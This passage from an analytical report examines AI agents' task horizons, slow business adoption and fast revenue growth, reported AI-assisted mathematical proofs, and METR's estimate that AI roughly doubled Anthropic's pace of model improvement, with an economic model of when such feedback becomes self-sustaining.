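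| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling about every five months. It would have grown 3.1-fold at the pace METR has measured since 2023, and twofold at METR's older pace of one doubling every seven months. Progress on these real tasks was therefore somewhat slower than the recent benchmark trend, but faster than the long-run one.

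The 80% horizon barely moved, which agrees with Naam. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates the curves from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The evidence for growth at lower success rates is much stronger and doesn't depend on a fitted curve. In October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long.

Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing at a persistent share of short ones. Naam's conclusion therefore depends a lot on his choice of an 80% success rate. That standard is sensible, or even lenient, for work that nobody will check. But a researcher who can look at the result and try again gets plenty of value from an agent that succeeds half the time.

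At the 50% level, the gap in March was also no bigger than METR would have expected. Lee's figures put the horizon of GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model on METR's chart, at about 6 hours. That is around seven times the 50 minutes on OpenAI's own tasks, which is within the tenfold difference that unfamiliarity could explain.

The estimate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate to agents, and OpenAI warns that this may have changed. As agents improve, people give them longer and more complex tasks. That would lower the success rate for tasks of a given length only if those tasks also became harder in some other way.

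Researchers may also have learned what agents are good at and given them more of that work. In OpenAI's September data, technical help and monitoring were among the uses that grew most, and they have the highest success rates in the November breakdown. Suppose half of an agent's work is monitoring, where it succeeds 79% of the time, and half is code for serving systems, where it succeeds 25% of the time. Its overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the work, the overall rate rises to 63% even though the agent hasn't improved at either task.

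### Short horizons and very large projects

Agents with real-task horizons of minutes or hours have also finished projects that would take people months. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher lists examples including a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large computer game. Of 19 software tasks that each take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

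The large projects all had exact specifications. A C compiler either translates a program correctly or it doesn't, and the original game defines how a port should behave. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports a similar case at Google, where agents are helping to translate projects of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. The old code fully specifies what the new code must do. Most of the requests a researcher types during the day are not specified nearly so exactly.

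The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is a broader test that AI companies don't choose for themselves. It measures how often AI systems can complete whole paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. AI still fails about five projects in six, but a sixfold rise in nine months suggests that progress isn't confined to benchmarks.

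### More code, but few more products

AI is spreading through the economy fairly slowly. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of businesses that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The increase is probably real, because the wording of the question stayed the same. But a firm that uses a chatbot for its newsletter counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI agents.

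McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), a survey of companies, found that 40% of those with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures come from managers, who may not be able to separate AI's effect on profit from other causes. Still, even a small effect would have counted, and the share reporting one did not rise as the use of agents spread.

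Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared stages of software production and found that AI's gains shrank at later stages. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. With a 180% increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

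One plausible reason is that people still have to review the code, decide what is worth releasing and find users for it, and AI has not sped up those steps as much. Another is that lower costs encourage people to write software they wouldn't otherwise have paid for. Zvi describes a programmer, Eli Tyre, who spent 70 hours of screen time over two months building software. Claude Fable estimated that the work would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. Even if the estimate is right, Tyre would probably never have spent $500,000 on it, so the labour saved greatly overstates the value created.

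### Discoveries and proofs

If AI is improving research, the number of discoveries should eventually rise, not just the amount of code. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this rise in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Their study came too early to include the most striking evidence, a run of mathematical results that autumn.

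In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The problem, which carries a $1 million prize, is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautioned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

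The biggest claim came in November. Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

It is safer to call this a reported proof until mathematicians outside Anthropic have confirmed it, although Zvi treats the hypothesis as proved. When Lean accepts a proof, a mistake in the individual steps is very unlikely. People still need to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture and that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions, but that is much less work than reading 76,000 lines. Formal recognition will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers prizes for both problems, waits at least two years after publication.

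If these results hold up, they are real achievements that can't be dismissed as benchmark gains. They also show how uneven AI's abilities are, since agents at OpenAI still fail at three-quarters of the code they write for serving models. Mathematics suits current AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer and failed attempts waste only computing time, while a task like booking a family holiday has neither advantage.

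### Narayanan's speed limit and Cotra's reply

The holiday example is close to one that Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. To work reliably, an AI travel agent must learn to handle unusual cases, and it will meet many of them only in real use. Developers have to wait for that experience to build up, and customers may not want to put up with the mistakes in the meantime.

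Narayanan thinks the consequences of errors explain much of what agents can and can't do well. A poor report from a research assistant wastes a few minutes, while a shopping agent's mistake costs money, so developers can release the research assistant earlier and improve it faster.

Cotra first replies that skills may transfer from tasks that are easy to practise. An AI system that has practised ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. She also suspects that reliability depends on one or two general abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. If so, developers could improve reliability across many jobs at once.

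Her other reply, which matters more to the pace of progress, was that developers might use AI mainly to speed up AI research and put only enough effort into products to keep the money coming in. A slow-moving economy would then do little to slow them, and the rest of the world would see the effects late and all at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

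He gave examples of what would change his mind. One was the arrival in 2025 or 2026 of a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. Another was evidence from inside AI companies that staff were deferring to AI across broad areas, including team leadership and large payments.

The evidence since then is mixed. Cotra's point about error correction has held up fairly well, since agents now finish jobs lasting several days by finding and fixing their own mistakes. Zvi reports that purchases through agents rose 80-fold from a tiny base in three months, as ordinary consumers began to find them useful. Narayanan expected this kind of application to come slowly, but the growth doesn't show that developers did without real-world learning. People had been using earlier agents for more than a year, and those agents' failures may have given developers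 the experience they needed.

Inside the companies, staff are not deferring to AI in the way Cotra feared. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced, and people set the research priorities. But by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were already doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day of human work. As Cotra described, a company that learns mainly from its own agents would not have to wait for the outside world to adopt AI.

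### Does adoption pay for the next generation?

Slow adoption could hold back AI progress by limiting the revenue that pays for computing power. But so far revenue has grown much faster than the business surveys suggest. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) put it at close to $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. A single source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

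A small number of heavy users can bring in a lot of money, which helps explain how revenue soared while only 22% of American firms used AI. The median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't charge its own staff, and few outside employers would pay that much. But if a million programmers elsewhere used agents at that rate and price, their use would bring in $600 billion a year, more than four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

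The two developers' revenue is still small compared with what companies spend on chips and data centres. Together they take in about $135 billion a year, while four large technology companies could invest about $740 billion in 2026. The comparison is loose, because data centres last for years and also serve other customers. Still, investors are paying for revenue they expect later, so weak adoption in 2026 won't reduce computing power until those expectations change.

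The delay could be about two years, since that is how long the largest data centres take to build. If customers disappointed investors in 2027, growth in computing power would probably slow around 2029. If the two companies' revenue doubled every year from late 2026, it would reach about $2.2 trillion by late 2030. Companies would have to spend about $5.5 trillion that year to keep up the recent growth in new computing power. Other AI companies would earn money too, but adoption would have to stay very fast for revenue to support that much investment.

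Adoption can slow research in the short run, because serving customers and running experiments require the same chips. Better software helps by reducing the computing power needed to serve customers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, according to The Tribune. If that saving comes entirely from using less computing power, the same chips can handle 25% more work, or the company can move some of them to research.

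### Does adoption supply the missing experience?

Slow adoption could also hold back progress by depriving developers of experience to train on. They do have plenty of conversations. The Tribune reports OpenAI's claim that more than a billion people and 2.5 million businesses use its products. Six months after opening an account, the average user interacts with them about 50% more each day than in the first month, and tries twice as many kinds of task.

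Conversations often don't show how the work turned out, which is the most useful information. A developer can see that a model drafted a contract, but usually not whether the contract held up in a dispute two years later. Many businesses also don't let developers train on their data. For work like this, Narayanan's speed limit seems plausible.

AI research is different because AI developers do it themselves. When an agent at OpenAI changes a training program, the company can see whether the next run went better, and it owns all the records. Some results take weeks and a lot of computing power, but none depend on whether a hospital adopts AI.

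Adoption therefore affects AI progress less through training data than through revenue, at least at the frontier. If adoption stays slow, AI will probably keep improving at programming, mathematics and AI research, while its abilities in work that developers can't observe fall further behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index might barely reflect this gap, because its benchmarks favour work that computers can check.

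## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR's best guess is that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI causes most of the increase. This is not yet recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build successors that do the same. Rough estimates suggest that better models now help research enough to raise the rate of progress, but not enough to keep raising it unless other inputs also grow.

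### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's 11-week study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Zvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. The two Anthropic researchers who know most about measuring the speed-up helped with the analysis.

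METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

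METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. Zvi may therefore be too generous when he infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. The public can check some of the reasoning about how fast Anthropic is improving, but very little of the reasoning about what is causing the improvement.

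### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's in-house index. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5-fold |
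| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7-fold |
| METR, AECI with newer unreleased models | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2-fold (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for noise in the scores but not for METR's choice of how to analyse them. Other reasonable choices give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

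Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. If adding the latest models raises the average slope, they must lie above the earlier line. A rate that is still rising would produce this pattern, but three models could also lie there by chance.

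METR had not expected this result. It doubted there would be a marked acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Most METR staff on the project changed their minds, though some disagreement remains. The investigators were not looking for a dramatic result, which is mildly reassuring, but outsiders cannot see the evidence that persuaded them.

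### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had reached a similar estimate before METR finished. In a public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

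The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given the uncertainty, so the dispute was about wording. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". The two estimates agree, but neither independently confirms the other because both use the company's data.

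The factor also matters to Anthropic's safety commitments. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models improve. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up in the following weeks, including where it stands against that policy.

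### Was Anthropic catching up?

Anthropic may have sped up partly because it was catching up with its rivals, as may have happened with its jump to Claude Mythos Preview. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, since the industry as a whole seems to have sped up less.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two other explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own series better reflects real ability and 1.4 is too low for Anthropic.

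Catching up with Google could explain a good part of the increase, but probably not a doubling. In November 2025, Anthropic's best public model was about 3 points behind Google's on the public index, where the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. To close that gap in a year, Anthropic would have had to gain 18 points, which is 1.2 times the frontier's rate. To finish the year 3 points ahead, it would have had to gain 21 points, or 1.4 times the rate. This comparison is rough because the AECI and the public index use different scales.

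The slow baseline that METR warned about would have a similar effect. If Anthropic's normal rate was a third higher than its average between March 2024 and October 2025, the speed-up drops from 1.9 to about 1.4.

These explanations lead to different predictions from the one about AI assistance. A company cannot keep catching up once it leads, and a slow start cannot make later progress keep accelerating. Anthropic's models now lead several comparisons, so if catching up was the main cause, Anthropic's pace should slow towards that of its rivals during 2027.

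### More people, more money, more experiments

Anthropic could also have sped up by spending more on research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the final training run is only a small part of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. It also cites estimates that the total staff of frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

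Growth in research staff, experiments or data can explain an acceleration only if these inputs are growing faster than before. If a company triples its research staff every year, its old rate of progress already reflects that growth. METR saw the figures needed to check this at Anthropic, but the public cannot see them.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that number very uncertain. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

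So far AI mostly helps people do research and rarely does it alone. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet on its own make the most important contributions to training a model. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Why uplift exceeds acceleration

In October, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, much more than a doubling. Both figures could be right, because a gain in individual productivity shrinks at several stages before it affects the rate of progress.

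Some of a researcher's work doesn't speed up at all. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at tasks that used to take 80% of the week, and no faster at the rest. Those tasks now take just under 7% of a week and the rest still take 20%, so the researcher is 3.75 times as productive overall.

Writing the code for an experiment faster doesn't make the experiment run faster. A training run that needs 1,000 chips for a week still needs them if an agent writes the code in an hour. More productive researchers can choose better experiments and waste fewer, but eventually the supply of chips limits how many they can run.

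Better algorithms are also only one source of progress. If effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year, fivefold from compute and threefold from algorithms, then doubling the rate at which capability scores rise requires 225-fold growth a year (15 × 15). If compute still grows fivefold, algorithms have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold, which helps explain METR's surprise.

Todd put the combined effect into two numbers earlier in 2026. He estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity produced a 1.2-fold gain in the rate of progress. If the relationship is a power law, then

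acceleration = uplift^*α*

and *α* = ln 1.2 / ln 1.6, or about 0.39. The next table applies this exponent to larger claims. The fourfold figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as Cunningham and colleagues report it. The sixfold figure follows from The Indian Express' report that staff gave half the October figure for Claude Mythos 5.

| Reported uplift | Where it comes from | Implied acceleration |
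|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Todd's estimate | 1.2-fold |
| 4-fold | Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7-fold |
| 6-fold | Staff using Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0-fold |
| 12-fold | Staff using the best internal model, October | 2.6-fold |

METR guesses that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would match an uplift of around fourfold, a third of the uplift suggested by the October polls. METR's Thomas Kwa more cautiously estimates an uplift of somewhat more than twofold, which would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

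The exponent comes from one pair of guesses, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast. It is probably least accurate for large uplifts. If researchers become 12 times as productive while the chip supply grows at its usual rate, they will be short of chips much more often than Todd's researchers were.

### Why self-reports mislead

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a 2025 METR trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

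The slowdown is little evidence about today's agents, because most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. How far they misjudged their own speed is more relevant. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while their estimates imply about 50, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce Anthropic's 12-fold figure only to between 8 and 9, so this bias alone cannot explain the difference between the polls and METR's estimate.

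Other problems are probably larger. The October figures came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, which people answered with little effort. People asked about AI's benefits may think of the tasks where it helps most and forget the time they spend in meetings or waiting. They may also count work they would never have done without AI. For example, an agent that makes 12 versions of a chart in the time one used to take saves no time if the researcher needed only one.

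In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the research section of the company's February risk report. METR concluded that the survey was of little use for judging risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it.

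The trend in self-reported uplift may be more useful than its level. If staff always exaggerate by the same factor, a reported rise from sixfold to 12-fold would still mean that true uplift doubled. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and they think surveys show a clear upward trend even though the size of the gains is hard to interpret. But exaggeration could grow with enthusiasm for AI, and the surveys sample different people.

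### When does feedback sustain itself?

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a tool that helps improve itself to fully automated research, so Cunningham and colleagues focus on *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI speeds up its own progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing.

Fully automating AI development wouldn't guarantee an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would unquestionably follow from a machine more intelligent than any human, because it could design even better machines. But it might not follow if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

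The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and the speed at which researchers improve it, written *Ȧ*. The growth rate of efficiency is *Ȧ*/*A*. If efficiency doubles and improvements also come twice as fast, the growth rate stays the same. It rises only if improvements come more than twice as fast. Economists express this with an elasticity, *ε*, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Without AI's help, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

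*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) > 1

Industries from farming to semiconductors have kept up steady growth only by putting more and more effort into research, and studies suggest the same is true of software and AI algorithms.

AI adds a second path. Better algorithms produce more capable models, *C*, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of this path is the product of its two steps, so the condition becomes

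*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

Suppose that, without AI, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up further improvements by 0.4%. For the total speedup to exceed 1%, the gain's effect through AI must add more than 0.6%.

### The 15% threshold

Researchers can't observe these elasticities directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities that they can estimate:

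*r* × *u* × *k* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. *u* is the percentage rise in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *k* is the number of index points gained from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.

They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI's work on compute and capability implies that *k* is about 0.065. The condition therefore holds if *u* is more than about 15%. They estimate that *u* has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report.

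With those values, a one-point gain on the index raises research effort by 9%. That eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 9%, which adds about 0.6 points to the index. This gain leads to another 0.34 points, then 0.2, and so on. Because each round is smaller, the feedback amplifies progress but can't sustain it on its own.

The 9% estimate is only as reliable as the self-reports it is based on. If engineers exaggerate their gains, the true figure is lower and further from the threshold.

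The threshold is just as uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress was about 10-fold a year. If research effort still grows threefold, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. Ho's guess is plausible because a 10-fold gain would by itself add about 15 points a year to the index, close to the observed rate. That would fit Epoch AI's view that recent progress came without much growth in training compute.

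Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew fivefold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would be about 22%. Their conclusion that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining therefore holds in the model only for the values they consider most plausible.

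### What a doubling implies about the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September, before METR's findings about Anthropic. Their condition can also show how strong the feedback must be to double the rate of progress. Let *x* be *r* × *u* × *k*, and suppose that staff and compute keep growing as before. Each point of progress from those inputs then brings *x* more points through AI, which bring *x*² more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − *x*) points, so progress eventually settles at that multiple of its rate without AI's help. The rate doubles when *x* is 1/2.

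| Extra research effort per index point | Strength of feedback, *x* | Eventual rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5-fold |
| 7.7% | 0.50 | 2-fold |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4-fold |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5-fold |
| 15.4% | 1.00 | No limit |

A twofold speed-up requires only half the feedback that a self-sustaining acceleration does. Even the threefold speed-up at the top of METR's plausible range would need an *x* of 0.67, or about 10% more research effort per point. METR's finding therefore fits the earlier estimate of 9% quite well and isn't evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

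This offers little comfort, because research takes time to affect models, so Anthropic's current rate may be lower than the one its current tools will eventually produce. The eventual rate also becomes more sensitive near the threshold. In the table, raising the effect of each index point from 5% to 7.7% increases the eventual rate by a third, while raising it from 9% to 12% nearly doubles it. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each index point has been growing lately, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

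Two of the paper's contributors, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR, so the paper is not an independent check on METR's view of AI research. It does use different data from the Anthropic study.

### One doubling, or a rate that keeps rising

If the feedback stays at a constant strength below the threshold, the rate of progress rises once and then levels off, so the line on a chart of index scores gets steeper and then stays straight. If the feedback keeps getting stronger, the line keeps bending upwards.

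A one-time increase in the rate of progress looks the same at first as a rate that keeps increasing. Suppose a company used to gain 15 points a year and gained 30 in the past year. If the new rate holds, it will gain another 60 points over the next two years. If the rate doubles every year, it will gain 180. METR has only about one year of data since the change, which is too little to tell which is happening. METR says there are signs that some growth rates have increased further recently, and lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

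Cunningham and colleagues also describe how feedback can produce a temporary "growth spurt". AI will probably help with some parts of training a model more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient. The compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold improvement. Even if that process needed no compute, the other would still need 50 units, so the improvement can never exceed twofold.

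Some parts of AI development can be improved only so far. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip use 50% of its theoretical capacity, better programs can at most double its output. AI agents are well suited to writing these programs because a quick test shows whether a new one is faster. Testing a new design for a whole model costs much more, so AI may speed up that research less.

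METR tentatively finds no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, which is evidence against an early end to the spurt. Cunningham and colleagues consider several possible shortages, including human judgement about which ideas to pursue, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and data. If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute as heavily as some studies suggest, compute for experiments is the most likely of these to run short.

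An acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. Only the first kind has to improve for the feedback to continue. AI could keep getting better at optimising training programs while its ability to run a business improves slowly, perhaps because good data on running a business are scarce. METR limits its claim of a doubling to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and isn't sure how it applies to less clearly defined work.

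### Money as a slower kind of feedback

Better models also bring in more revenue, which buys more chips for the next generation. Todd found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of that acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about 10-fold a year, compared with 3- to 4-fold at OpenAI. If those rates had continued, the industry's growth rate would have risen simply because Anthropic made up a larger share of total revenue.

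Feedback through money can add to feedback through research. In the model, progress can accelerate even when research feedback alone is too weak, as long as the two together are strong enough. But feedback through money is slow because data centres take years to build. It probably didn't cause the speed-up that METR measured, since training compute at Anthropic did not start growing faster.

Todd has also extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI leads. His projection, which Zvi quotes, is that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that the last parts of the work will be as easy to automate as the first, but the remaining parts are probably the ones current models do worst. Even if a lab automated all its research, the speed of its experiments would still limit its progress.

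Better data would narrow the range of plausible answers considerably. The most important unknown is how laboratories divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much goes to running agents. They suggest that companies could randomly give teams different amounts of staff and compute or, much more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
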